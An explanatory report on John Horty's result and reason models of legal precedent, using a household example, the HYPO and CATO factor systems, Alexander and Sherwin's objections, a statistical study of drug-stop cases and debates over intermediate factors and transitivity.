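# John Horty's result model and reason model of legal precedent

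## How a past decision can bind a later court

In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts make part of the law by deciding disputes. Legislatures have left much of contract, tort and trusts to judges, whose past decisions are the law on those subjects. The doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided"), requires courts to respect these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that the modern doctrine covers even decisions that the later court thinks wrong.

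John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, has given two exact accounts of how precedent binds later courts. In the result model, which appeared in 2004, a precedent controls a later case only if that case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty 2011) added the reason model, which also requires later courts to follow the ranking of reasons implicit in earlier decisions.

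Precedential constraint is the limit that past decisions place on what a later court may decide. In the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) says that a theory of it must explain at least how past cases constrain later ones and how that mechanism still leaves courts free to develop the law. Law students learn to argue from precedent early and without much trouble, but theorists have found it much harder to say what the techniques rest on. Part of the difficulty is that explaining the constraint tends to make the freedom harder to explain, and vice versa. If a court had to apply every earlier rule to the letter, it could not respond to unforeseen circumstances, but if it could rewrite earlier rules as it pleased, it would hardly be constrained.

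### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A judgment normally sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling on that question and the result. The ruling is called the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. It is the ground on which the court based its decision, and this report treats it as the rule of the case. The ratio binds later courts, but the judges' other remarks (*obiter dicta*) do not.

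The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the law of trusts. A trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and the recipient, who knew nothing of the breach, wants to keep it. The court orders her to return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, and paid nothing for it. Those three facts make up the ratio. Her good faith and the trustee's legal power to transfer the property both favour her, but the court finds that they do not outweigh the other three facts.

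Suppose a second case has the same three facts. The court may follow the precedent by applying its ratio and ordering the property back. It may instead distinguish the precedent, declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. For example, this recipient may have relied on the gift and used the property as security for a loan. The court can rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her detriment may keep it, and the first decision remains good law for everyone else. The court may also overrule the precedent, which removes its authority.

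Only some courts have the power to overrule. The English Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court and ordinarily cannot overrule itself, but it and every court below it may distinguish the decisions of both. Precedent therefore requires a court either to follow an earlier decision or to distinguish it. Mullins (2026) starts from the same formulation in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

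Distinguishing makes the theory difficult. When a lower court distinguishes a precedent, it declines to apply a higher court's rule to a case that plainly meets the rule's conditions, and common-law lawyers do not regard this as disobedience.

### Emma, Max and two views of rules

Horty illustrates the competing views with a family. Jack and Jo have two children, Emma, who has just turned nine, and Max, who is twelve. The parents have agreed to respect each other's decisions about the children as precedents. One night Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next day Max asks Jack the same question. He has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because the homework is unfinished.

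Max can complain that Jo's decision seems to have set a household rule that children aged nine or over can stay up, and that he is twelve.

On the strict rule model, Max is right. This model, which Horty's book calls the "serious rule model", requires a court to apply a precedent's rule wherever the rule fits, unless the court has the authority to overrule the precedent and does so. Jack has promised to respect Jo's decisions, so he seems unable to overrule them, and Max should get his television. The model's main defenders are the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who argue in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004) that it is better than compromises in which judges reason from the results of past cases or from principles implicit in them. They say its main drawback is its seeming resistance to change, and they propose refinements to make it more open to reform.

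The strict model explains simply how precedents bind, since it holds that they bind just as statutes do. It also provides what people usually want from rules, which is predictable, uniform treatment of a whole class of cases despite differences of detail. But it doesn't allow for distinguishing. Rigoni (2014) raises this objection against strict rule theories, and it is a serious one because no common lawyer could practise competently without knowing how to distinguish a case.

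Horty calls the view that supports Jack the standard model, because it is arguably the most common among legal theorists. Its defenders include A. W. B. Simpson, Joseph Raz and Edward Levi, who wrote in 1949 that common law rules "change from case to case and are remade with each case". The idea behind it goes back to Aristotle, who held that general laws sometimes go wrong in particular cases and need correction. He compared the correction to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. On this model Jack may distinguish Emma's case, since she had done her homework and Max has not. His decision then changes the law of the household by adding a rule that children who have not done their homework cannot stay up, and by amending Jo's rule so that it lets children of nine or over stay up unless they have not done their homework.

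This raises a puzzle that Simpson called a paradox. If Jack can amend Jo's rule whenever he dislikes where it leads, in what sense does the rule constrain him? Raz, building on Simpson, replied that later courts may change a rule only within limits, and Horty states these as two conditions:

1. The court may only narrow the rule, by adding further restrictions to it.
2. The narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced it, and of any other case in which a court has relied on it.

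Jack's amendment meets both conditions. It adds a restriction, and Emma still gets to stay up because she had done her homework. Other amendments would also have kept Max from the television but would have broken one of the conditions. If Jack had replaced Jo's rule with one that lets girls stay up, he would have broken the first condition, because the new rule covers children the old one did not, such as a seven-year-old girl. If he had limited the rule to children of nine or over who have finished their dinner, he would have met the first condition but broken the second, because Emma had not finished her dinner and Jo still let her stay up.

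The conditions therefore exclude some distinctions, but fewer than one might hope, because no two cases are alike in every respect. Suppose that Max had done his homework, and that Emma had asked on a Monday and Max on a Tuesday. Jack could then have announced that children of nine or over can stay up except on Tuesdays. That narrows Jo's rule and preserves Emma's outcome, but it is plainly a dodge. Theorists have proposed further limits to prevent this. Raz suggested that the later court should make only those changes that the earlier court would have made if faced with the new facts, and Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, courts in practice often distinguish cases without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and they do not typically begin with a presumption against doing so.

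Treating distinguishing as an amendment is also odd. It would mean that the lowest court can rewrite the highest court's rules, though only in this way. Lawyers also tend to think that the law was open to a distinction all along, rather than that it changed on the day a court drew it. Horty asks why a court, which would amend a rule only if it believed the amendment was an improvement, should confine itself to improvements that meet these two conditions. His answer relies on the reason model, which he proves to be equivalent to the standard model even though it does not locate the constraint in rules.

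### Describing cases by their factors

Unlike the day of the week, the homework is a legitimate reason to treat Max differently, because it bears on whether a child should stay up. A precise theory of precedent has to record which facts are relevant and which side each one favors. Horty took his way of recording this from computer programs that other researchers had built to generate arguments about legal cases.

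The first of these was HYPO, a system for American trade secrets law that Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s as a doctoral student of Edwina Rissland. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that it had to deal with cases that courts hold to be alike but that can look nothing alike on their bare facts. In one well-known line of decisions, courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to an automobile because each was dangerous without appearing so. HYPO therefore compared its 33 cases along 13 "dimensions", legally significant aspects of a dispute. On the fullest kind of dimension, a case could lie anywhere between a point wholly favouring the plaintiff and one wholly favouring the defendant.

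After moving to Pittsburgh, Ashley worked with Vincent Aleven on a successor, CATO, to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a legally relevant fact that is either present or absent and favours the same side in every case. CATO used 26 factors to describe 148 cases. For example, one factor favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, and another favours the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the secret during negotiations.

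The change loses some detail. HYPO graded a plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, whereas CATO had one factor for having taken measures and another for having taken none. The person who codes the case decides where a fact stops helping one side and starts helping the other, so the parties can no longer argue about it. In return, distinctions become very easy to find. A defendant can distinguish a precedent that a plaintiff won by pointing to any factor for the plaintiff that only the old case has, or any factor for the defendant that only the new case has. Differences in the other direction only strengthen the plaintiff's case.

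Horty's notation builds on factors of this kind. A fact situation, *X*, is the set of factors present in a dispute. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A rule, *r*, has the form *W* → *s*, where *W* is a reason and *s* is the outcome that it favours. A case is then a fact situation, a rule and an outcome:

*c* = ⟨*X*, *r*, *s*⟩

The outcome must favor one of the two sides, the rule must support that outcome, and every factor in the rule's reason must be present in the facts (*W* ⊆ *X*). A case base is the set of past cases that bind the court. Mullins writes only the reason in the middle place, where Horty writes the rule, but the rule can be recovered from the reason and the outcome next to it.

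The notation makes three simplifications. One, taken from CATO, is that each factor favours a fixed side, whatever else is true of the case. In practice, the side a fact favours can depend on the other facts, as when a parent thinks that an older child with an exam in the morning needs the sleep more.

Reasoning in the model also takes a single step, from factors to outcome, which is why Mullins calls it "flat". Real courts often decide intermediate questions first, and CATO itself grouped its factors under more abstract ones, so that a promise not to disclose a secret counted towards the existence of a confidentiality agreement. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty describe later work that adds such steps to the reason model.

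The assumption furthest from legal practice is that each case comes with one clear rule. Judges seldom state the ratio of a decision, and when they do, their exact wording is not binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable to her. Its rule might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Horty's notation presupposes that someone has already settled such questions.

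The household is simpler, and four factors are enough to describe both of its cases.

| Factor | Meaning | Favours | Emma | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | aged nine or over | staying up | present | present |
| *C* | chores done | staying up | present | present |
| *D* | dinner not finished | going to bed | present | present |
| *H* | homework not done | going to bed | absent | present |

With "stay" and "bed" as the two outcomes, the decisions of Jo and Jack become:

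- Emma's case: ⟨{*A*, *C*, *D*}, {*A*} → stay, stay⟩
- Max's case: ⟨{*A*, *C*, *D*, *H*}, {*H*} → bed, bed⟩

Jo's rule includes only Emma's age. The chores also favored Emma, but Jo did not rely on them. The unfinished dinner counted against her but did not change the result. Jack relied only on the homework, although he could have cited the dinner as well.

The table records Emma's finished homework only as the absence of *H*, which assumes that homework is a duty and earns a child no extra credit. Another coder might list it as a third factor in her favour. The choice calls for judgement, because the absence of a factor for one side does not always help the other. Mullins points out that bribing an employee counts against the defendant in a trade secrets case, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defence. The table also ignores the three-year age difference between the children.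 Max's age could have made his claim stronger than Emma's on a dimension of the kind HYPO used, but as factor *A* it counts the same. *H* is therefore the only difference between the two fact situations.

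## The result model: a precedent binds only in stronger cases

Larry Alexander described the result model in a 1989 article, *Constrained by Precedent*, and argued against it. Horty defended it in his 2004 paper. On this model, the rule an earlier court announced has no authority. Only the facts and outcome of the earlier case bind later courts, and they bind *a fortiori* ("from the stronger"), so a side that won before must win again whenever its position is at least as strong. In his 2025 book, Horty renamed the view the a fortiori model because Alexander had also used "result model" for the standard model.

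### Comparing two cases

Horty had to say exactly when a position is "at least as good", and he did so with factors. Take two fact situations, *X* and *Y*, and two sides, *s* and *t*. Write *X*ₛ for the factors in *X* that favour *s*, and *X*ₜ for those that favour *t*. Then *Y* is at least as strong as *X* for side *s* if both of these conditions hold:

- *X*ₛ ⊆ *Y*ₛ, meaning that *Y* has every factor for *s* that *X* had
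- *Y*ₜ ⊆ *X*ₜ, meaning that *Y* has no factor against *s* that *X* lacked

If side *s* won on facts *X*, a later court must decide for *s* in every situation that is at least as strong for *s* as *X*. A case base is consistent when no two of its decisions conflict under this constraint.

Suppose another child matches Emma, whose facts were {*A*, *C*, *D*}, but has finished dinner, which leaves {*A*, *C*}. Both factors for staying up are still present and the one factor against is gone, so the parents must let this child stay up. Max also has unfinished homework, *H*, against him, so his position is not at least as strong as Emma's, and Jack may decide either way. He can send Max to bed without making the case base inconsistent or amending any of Jo's rules.

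Often neither of two cases is at least as strong as the other. For example, suppose a nine-year-old skipped her chores and an eight-year-old did them, and both finished their dinner and homework. Their facts are {*A*} and {*C*} respectively, so each child has a factor that the other lacks. A parent may feel sure that age matters more than chores, but the ordering cannot represent that judgement.

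As a result, the model constrains fairly little. Four factors give 2⁴ = 16 possible fact situations. Emma's case settles two of them, her own and the one with dinner finished. Jack's decision against Max settles four more, because a child who has finished neither dinner nor homework must go to bed, whatever the child's age and chores. The other ten remain open. One of them is {*A*}, a nine-year-old who has finished dinner and homework but skipped the chores. Nothing on the list counts against this child, and Jo let Emma stay up because of her age alone. The parents may still refuse, because Emma had done her chores and this child has not.

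A precedent settles more situations when the winner had few factors in its favour and many against it than when the winner was always likely to win. If there are *p* possible factors for the winning side, and the case contained *a* of them and *b* factors for the loser, the precedent settles 2^(*p* − *a* + *b*) situations.

In a realistic field of law, the open area is enormous. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, about 67 million, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) concludes that a court can too easily escape a precedent by pointing to some distinguishing factor. It proposes applying the model separately to each issue in a case. In its analysis of trade secrets law, each question depends directly on at most five elements, so at most 32 precedents would settle any one question, and fewer than 150 would settle them all. But this approach requires agreement on how to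 divide a case into issues.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought that an ordering of cases by strength would be unattractive and perhaps incoherent. Alexander and Sherwin (2010), in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, the Spanish edition of their 2007 essay "Judges as Rule Makers", retrace his argument and reply to Horty. It has five premises:

1. A later court knows the facts of a precedent only from the earlier court's description.
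2. The later court needs a standard for telling which differences between the cases are relevant.
3. It must also know which side each relevant fact favours.
4. It can compare facts on opposite sides only if they share a common measure of weight.
5. If they do share one, mistaken decisions will distort the law far beyond their own subject.

Suppose an opinion records only that the plaintiff was injured while driving a car that the defendant had made, and that the defendant won. If later courts treat these facts as all that mattered, every driver who sues the maker of the car they were injured in will lose, and a court could gain great power over future cases by keeping its statement of facts short. If later courts treat unmentioned facts as absent, they can almost always avoid following the precedent. Alexander and Sherwin imagine a precedent in which a car sold with defective tyres collapsed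 on the road and the defendant won. A later court that prefers the plaintiff can simply point out that the new car was expensive, since the earlier opinion did not mention a price.

The natural reply is that the price is irrelevant, but Alexander and Sherwin ask how the court knows this. It may be relying on an unstated rule that the duty of care does not vary with price, but then that rule decides the case. Or it may be relying on a principle drawn from past cases as a whole, which is a different theory of precedent that they also reject. Courts face a similar problem in deciding which side a fact favours. Whether a high price favours the buyer depends on whether it is fair and efficient to protect the higher expectations of people who pay more. A court that has to work this out for itself can make the same mistakes as it would without precedent.

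To illustrate the problem of weight, they measure outcomes in units of utility. In their example, a court wrongly finds for a defendant when a decision for the plaintiff would have produced ten more units. From then on, defendants must win every case in which the balance favours the plaintiff by ten units or fewer, so a ruling about an accident could control a dispute about a contract. If there is also a precedent in which the balance favoured the plaintiff by one unit and the plaintiff won, every case between one and ten units is *a fortiori* for both sides. Without a common measure, they argue, nobody can make the comparison.

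Horty's ordering shows that the premise about a common measure is false. Once Jo has decided that Emma should stay up despite her unfinished dinner, we can tell that Emma's case would have been at least as strong with the dinner finished, without knowing how much stronger it was than the case against her. Alexander and Sherwin accept this. Precedents about accidents also no longer spread to contracts, because a precedent applies only to cases that have all of the winner's factors, and a contract dispute will normally lack those of an accident case.

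Horty acknowledged in 2004 that precedents can still require a court to decide for both sides. This happens only if an earlier court went against a binding precedent; a merely mistaken decision is not enough. Suppose that *Y* is at least as strong for *s* as a case *X* that *s* won, and at least as strong for *t* as a case *Z* that *t* won. The ordering for one side is the reverse of the ordering for the other, so *Z* is at least as strong for *s* as *Y*, and therefore as *X*. Yet *t* won *Z*, so the court that decided the later of *X* and *Z* must have gone against a binding precedent. In the example with one and ten units, too, whichever decision came second had already broken the constraint.

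The premises about description, relevance and direction still hold in a weaker form. Horty takes as given the list of factors and the side each one favours. Alexander and Sherwin go too far in suggesting that any such standard turns the model into a rule model, since listing a high price as a factor for the buyer does not decide who wins. But they are right that results alone cannot bind a court. Someone has to supply the list, and if every court could add factors at will, precedent would no longer constrain them.

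Horty has an answer to the worry that a short statement of facts works like a rule. Suppose fact *a* favours the plaintiff, facts *b* and *c* favour the defendant, and the plaintiff wins under the rule "if *a*, *b* and *c*, decide for the plaintiff". A later case has the same facts and one more, *d*, which favours the defendant. The rule requires a decision for the plaintiff in the new case, but the result model allows the court to decide for either side. Alexander and Sherwin grant the difference but add that the earlier court can still control a wide range of cases by leaving facts out of its statement.

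Their main rejoinder is that Horty has saved the model by making its constraint minimal, because a single new fact in the loser's favour frees the later court to decide as it thinks best. This is the most damaging part of the criticism, and the household example supports it, since ten situations are open with only four factors. A defender can say that a new fact against the winner is a good reason to think again. That reply is much less convincing for the nine-year-old who skipped her chores, because no factor counts against her and the model still does not protect her.

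### Precedents that conflict in practice

Courts sometimes break the constraint, so a usable version of the model has to handle conflicting precedents. If Jack had sent the child with facts {*A*, *C*} to bed despite Emma's case, the next child with Emma's facts would have precedents for both outcomes. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) proposes resolving such conflicts according to when each case was decided and how the courts rank.

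In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, a paper from the 2025 JURIX conference on legal knowledge systems, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray used statistics instead. They took 201 American cases from the DIAS (Drug-Interdiction Auto-Stop) dataset. In each case, a court had to decide whether police had enough suspicion of drug offences to prolong a motorist's detention. Annotators had coded each opinion for 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour or inconsistent answers, all of which favour the prosecution. The courts found enough suspicion in about 62% of the cases.

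When all the factors favor the prosecution, the ordering is very simple. A case that the prosecution won applies to any new case with at least the same factors, and a case that it lost applies to any new case with no factors beyond those in the lost case. The decisions were far from consistent. In some cases the prosecution won when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, and in others it lost with that factor and others present.

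Their method, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator (LOPA), first scores each precedent's reliability. Among the other training cases to which the precedent applies, LOPA counts how many had the same outcome and how many had the opposite one. It turns the two counts into a probability distribution, which is wider when there are fewer cases. For a new case, it collects the precedents that apply and drops any that a closer precedent for the same side makes redundant. It then combines the rest by Bayes' rule, starting from how often each side wins overall and treating the precedents as independent evidence.

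Morello and colleagues compared LOPA with three other extensions of the result model and with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The strict version answers only when all the applicable precedents agree. Binary majority counts precedents equally, and Bayesian majority weights each one by its reliability. The researchers trained every method on 80% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each outcome and has a maximum of 1. In the last column, an unanswered case counts as a prediction for the prosecution.

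| Method | Cases answered | Score on answered cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.70% | 0.8411 | 0.7331 |
| Binary majority | 82.93% | 0.7862 | 0.7505 |
| Bayesian majority | 85.93% | 0.7795 | 0.7500 |
| LOPA | 85.93% | 0.7828 | 0.7535 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.7400 | 0.7400 |

The gap between the strict version and LOPA suggests that about 17% of test cases had applicable precedents on both sides, while another 14% had none. The differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods confidently, since each test set had only about 40 cases. LOPA has a clearer advantage in explanation, because it used an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, compared with 6.14 for Bayesian majority.

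In one case that the prosecution lost, the motorist was nervous, refused consent and gave suspicious answers, and the annotators also marked a catch-all factor, "Other". Two precedents favoured the prosecution and one favoured the motorist, so a simple count predicted the wrong outcome. LOPA dropped the prosecution precedent that shared fewer factors with the new case, rated the motorist's precedent as more reliable than the other prosecution precedent, and predicted the outcome correctly.

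These results concern prediction, and a precedent can predict a later decision well without binding the later court. The dataset also has no dates, so it cannot show which court departed from which. Some of the conflicts may come from how the factors were coded. Morello and colleagues observe that strong signs, such as a powerful smell of marijuana, tend to appear in cases the prosecution won, and weaker ones, such as syringes, in cases it lost. Grading the factors by strength would probably remove some of the inconsistency.

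### The dispute over intermediate concepts

A dispute about a more elaborate version of the model also mainly concerns differences in strength. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) added intermediate legal concepts between the factors and the outcome, so that a precedent can bind a court on an intermediate question as well as on the final result.

In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon (2023) argued that such concepts help to explain decisions but should not constrain them. He compared two American trade secrets cases. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, although a competitor could have worked out the secret by reverse engineering. In *MBL v. Diekman*, the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information,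 and the defendant won. In both cases, the intermediate factors were the protection of the information, which favored the plaintiff, and its availability, which favored the defendant. If *Mason* established that protection outweighs availability, the court in *MBL* would have had to find for the plaintiff. Bench-Capon thinks the court was right to find for the defendant, because information that competitors already have is far more available than information they might one day work out.

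In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (December 2025) answered Bench-Capon with an example he had discussed, about the same family and a request for ice cream. Max had folded his clothes but had been inattentive in class, and Jo let him have some. Emma had made her bed but had interrupted her teacher. If Max's case shows that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, Jack must give Emma ice cream too. Bench-Capon thinks Jack could reasonably refuse, on the ground that interrupting a teacher is worse than inattention.

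They reply in part that the hierarchical result model binds Jack only if someone has already applied the intermediate concept to Emma. If her case records only that she made her bed, Max's case does not control it, because she did not fold her clothes. But if Jack has accepted that Emma, like Max, tidied her room, she must get the ice cream.

In cases where strength matters, dimensions, which come in degrees, replace the intermediate factors. Suppose that Max scores 2 for behaviour at home and 3 for behaviour at school, and that Emma scores 3 at home and has no school score yet. Max's case binds Jack only if Emma does at least as well on both. She does better at home, but the precedent cannot guarantee her a 3 at school because she interrupted the teacher and Max did not, so Jack may refuse. If she had only been inattentive, as Max was, Jack would have had to say yes.

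This answers Bench-Capon's objection while keeping intermediate concepts, which Canavotto and Horty had also defended for their own hierarchical version of the reason model. Prakken and van Woerkom add that the objection, if sound, would also count against the ordinary result model, since bribing an employee can be more or less serious but a single factor records only that it happened. They leave open whether their model fits the common law as it stands. The model also requires more judgment from whoever describes the cases, who must decide how well a child behaved as well as what the child did. Prakken and van Woerkom chose the scores of 2 and 3 for the example.

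## The reason model: ranked reasons and default rules

The reason model grew out of a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), Lamond argued that precedents do not create rules, because the practice of distinguishing is hard to reconcile with the usual accounts of what rules do. In his view, a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in the case before the court, and later courts must treat that case as correctly decided.

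In the household example, this means Jack has to accept that Jo was right to treat Emma's age as reason enough to let her stay up with her dinner unfinished. But Jo never had to weigh missing homework, so Jack can send Max to bed over it without disagreeing with Jo.

McBride's *No Reasons* (2018) objects that Lamond misdescribes Raz's rule-based account in important ways, so the gap between rules and reasons may be narrower than Lamond thought. Horty's version depends less on that dispute because it keeps the rules but lets other considerations defeat them.

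### Reading a ranking off a decision

Suppose a court decides for side *s* on facts *X*, under the rule *W* → *s*. The court considered every factor in *X* that favored the losing side *t* and still thought *W* was enough. So *W* outranks all of those factors together, and therefore any subset of them. A reason that adds further factors for *s* to *W* is at least as strong as *W*, so it outranks them too.

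Horty turned this into a definition in 2011. Let *U* be a reason for the loser and *V* a reason for the winner. The case establishes that *U* < *V*, meaning that *V* has priority over *U*, if both of these conditions hold:

- *U* ⊆ *X*ₜ, meaning that the facts of the case contained every factor in *U*
- *W* ⊆ *V*, meaning that *V* includes the reason the court cited

Emma's facts were {*A*, *C*, *D*} and Jo cited {*A*}. The case establishes that {*D*} < {*A*}, so being nine or over outranks an unfinished dinner. It also establishes that {*D*} < {*A*, *C*}, but not that {*D*} < {*C*}, because Jo never said that the chores alone would have been enough.

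The priority ordering of a case base contains every ranking that at least one of its cases establishes. A case base is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons, its ordering contains both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U*. Precedent constrains a court that starts with a consistent case base in only one way. The court may decide for a side on a given reason only if adding the decision keeps the case base consistent. If no reason in the facts would let the court decide consistently for one side, it must decide for the other.

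The requirement applies to the court's reason as well as its result, so a court may be free to reach an outcome on one ground but not on another.

Two decisions for opposite sides conflict exactly when each court's cited reason was also present in the other case and lost there. Suppose one case establishes *U* < *V* and the other *V* < *U*. Then *U* contains the second court's cited reason and lies within the losing factors of the first case, so the second court's reason lost in the first case. The same argument applied to *V* shows that the first court's reason lost in the second. Conversely, if each cited reason lost in the other case, then each case ranks its own court's reason above the other's, so the decisions conflict.

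### Jack's options

Max's facts are {*A*, *C*, *D*, *H*}. The table sets out four decisions Jack might make, with the strongest ranking that each would add.

| Outcome | Reason cited | Ranking added | Consistent with Emma's case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | {*D*} | {*A*, *C*} < {*D*} | no |
| bed | {*H*} | {*A*, *C*} < {*H*} | yes |
| bed | {*D*, *H*} | {*A*, *C*} < {*D*, *H*} | yes |
| stay | {*A*} | {*D*, *H*} < {*A*} | yes |

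Jack cannot cite the unfinished dinner alone as his reason for refusing, because that would rank it above being nine or over, and Jo has already ranked them the other way. He can cite the unfinished homework, which played no part in Emma's case, either alone or together with the dinner. Citing both would constrain later decisions less. Suppose a ten-year-old has done the chores and finished dinner but not the homework. This child would have to go to bed if Jack had cited the homework alone, but the parents could still decide either way if he had cited both.

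These results match the two Raz/Simpson conditions on narrowing a rule. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that the match holds in general and argued that courts are better seen as building up a shared ranking of reasons than as making and amending rules. On this view, a court that thinks it is improving a rule should keep to those conditions because an amendment that broke them would contradict a ranking settled by an earlier court.

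The last row shows how a precedent can gain force without any change in the rules. If Jack had followed Jo and let Max stay up because of his age, the household would still have had only one rule, {*A*} → stay, but the ordering would now include {*D*, *H*} < {*A*}. Neither parent could later refuse a child of nine or over because of homework, either alone or together with dinner. They would need a new reason, such as a fever. Adam Rigoni, who traces the idea to Lamond, says a rule becomes entrenched in this way, because each time a court applies it against a new set of opposing reasons, later courts have fewer ways to distinguish it.

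### Why Horty does not make the ordering transitive

Horty's ranking of reasons is not transitive, so *U* < *V* and *V* < *Z* together do not guarantee *U* < *Z*.

Mullins (2022), in *Two Factor-Based Models of Precedential Constraint*, illustrates how decisions rank reasons with old disputes over wild animals, which he treats as decisions of a single court. In *Pierson v Post*, a man killed a fox that another man was hunting with hounds. The hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox, even though hunting foxes was arguably useful to society. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), a man fired guns to scare ducks away from Keeble's land. Keeble won because he was hunting on his own land, although he did not possess the ducks either. Lack of possession therefore outranks social usefulness, and hunting on one's own land outranks lack of possession.

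Mullins then adds an imaginary case in which the defendant wins because he was competing with the plaintiff, who was hunting on his own land. If a plaintiff doing something socially useful sued a competitor, and there were no other factors, a transitive ordering would rank competition above usefulness. The defendant would have to win, even though no court had ever weighed one against the other.

Horty's worry comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. The ordering collects the judgements of many courts, and a group's combined preferences can form a cycle even when no member's own preferences do. Without transitivity, a court is bound only by comparisons that some court has made.

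Without transitivity, the model allows such circles. If the court in the last case decided for the plaintiff, the four rankings would form a circle, yet the case base would count as consistent because no single pair is ranked both ways. Mullins accepts that there are good reasons to leave transitivity out but thinks the question deserves more attention, partly because a model that handles matters of degree seems to need transitivity.

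### Rules that can lose

Horty's rules come from default logic, a family of formal systems for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new premise can take away a conclusion that already followed. Horty's earlier paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) used this logic to build a general theory of reasons, in which a reason is the premise of a default rule. The facts trigger a rule when they satisfy its premise, but a stronger triggered rule that supports the opposite conclusion can still override it.

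For example, Emma's facts trigger both {*A*} → stay and {*D*} → bed. The logic needs a priority between these rules to choose an outcome, and the reason model takes it from past cases. Jo's decision establishes that {*D*} < {*A*}, so the first rule overrides the second for any later child with the same facts. After Jack refuses Max over the homework, a child like Max triggers both Jo's rule and Jack's, and Jack's overrides Jo's because {*A*} < {*H*}. The wording of Jo's rule hasn't changed, and it still applies to children who have done their homework. A low court that distinguishes a high court's decision therefore leaves the high court's rule unchanged.

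The way lawyers cite cases supports this picture. Rigoni points to *Police Department v. Mosley* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court repeated the principle that the government may not restrict expression because of its content. Ten years later, *New York v. Ferber* made an exception for child pornography. Lawyers have to cite *Ferber* for that exception, whereas they could cite *Mosley* if distinguishing amended the earlier rule.

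The constraint requires only that a decision keep the case base consistent, not that a court apply every binding rule. In Horty's default logic, a rule is binding if the facts trigger it and no other rule conflicts with it or defeats it. Requiring courts to apply every such rule would bring back the strict rule model. Before Jack decides, Jo's rule is binding among the existing rules, because it is the only one in the household and Max's age triggers it. Jack can still satisfy the constraint by introducing his own rule, {*H*} → bed, and ranking it above Jo's.

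This leaves open how Jack should choose when precedent permits either outcome. In *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), Horty starts from what he calls natural reasoning, in which a decision-maker weighs the reasons by their own priorities. He then adapts the default logic to precedent by adding the rankings from past cases as fixed information, and shows that the resulting decisions satisfy the reason model. Suppose Jack privately thinks that an unfinished dinner matters more than a child's age. Emma's case overrides that view. No past case compares age with homework, so Jack decides that question by his own priorities. In Horty's view, the result vindicates the idea that precedents bind through rules, as long as the rules are defeasible.

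### Outweighing or excluding

Lamond's 2005 paper also contained an idea that Horty did not take up. Joseph Raz had argued that authority gives people "protected" reasons, each of which combines a reason to do something with a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. A soldier with an order, for instance, has a reason to carry it out and a reason not to act on his own doubts about it. Lamond suggested that precedents work the same way. On this reading, Emma's case bars the parents from basing a refusal on an unfinished dinner when a child is nine or over, rather than showing that her age outweighed the dinner.

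Mullins (2020), in *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint*, made this reading precise and showed that it is equivalent to Horty's. In his version, the reason a court cites excludes every reason for the losing side that the facts supported. Two decisions conflict when each court's cited reason excludes the other's. This matches the quick test for a conflict in Horty's ordering, so the two versions allow exactly the same decisions.

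The explanation differs. English judges have followed precedents while describing the result as "bordering on the absurd", as one did in *R v Pigg* (1982). Mullins thinks exclusion fits this experience better because, on that account, a judge can believe the losing side has the stronger reason and still not be free to act on it.

His 2022 paper illustrates the point with *Young v Hitchens* (1844). A commercial fisherman had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival rowed up, disturbed them and caught them himself. The fisherman lost because he had never had possession. Suppose a later court hears a similar claim from someone else hunting for a living, and believes that protecting livelihoods matters more than a clear rule about possession. Mullins puts both versions into Horty's default logic, and the defendant wins under each. The exclusion version keeps the later court's conclusion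 that the plaintiff had the stronger reason, while the ranking version discards it by giving rankings from past cases priority over the court's own.

Ranking also differs from exclusion in that rankings could be made transitive, while exclusion does not naturally pass from a stronger reason to a weaker one. In Horty's example, a colonel tells a soldier to ignore a major's orders because the major is drunk. A captain, who ranks below the major, then gives an order. The soldier has no reason to ignore the captain, who is sober.

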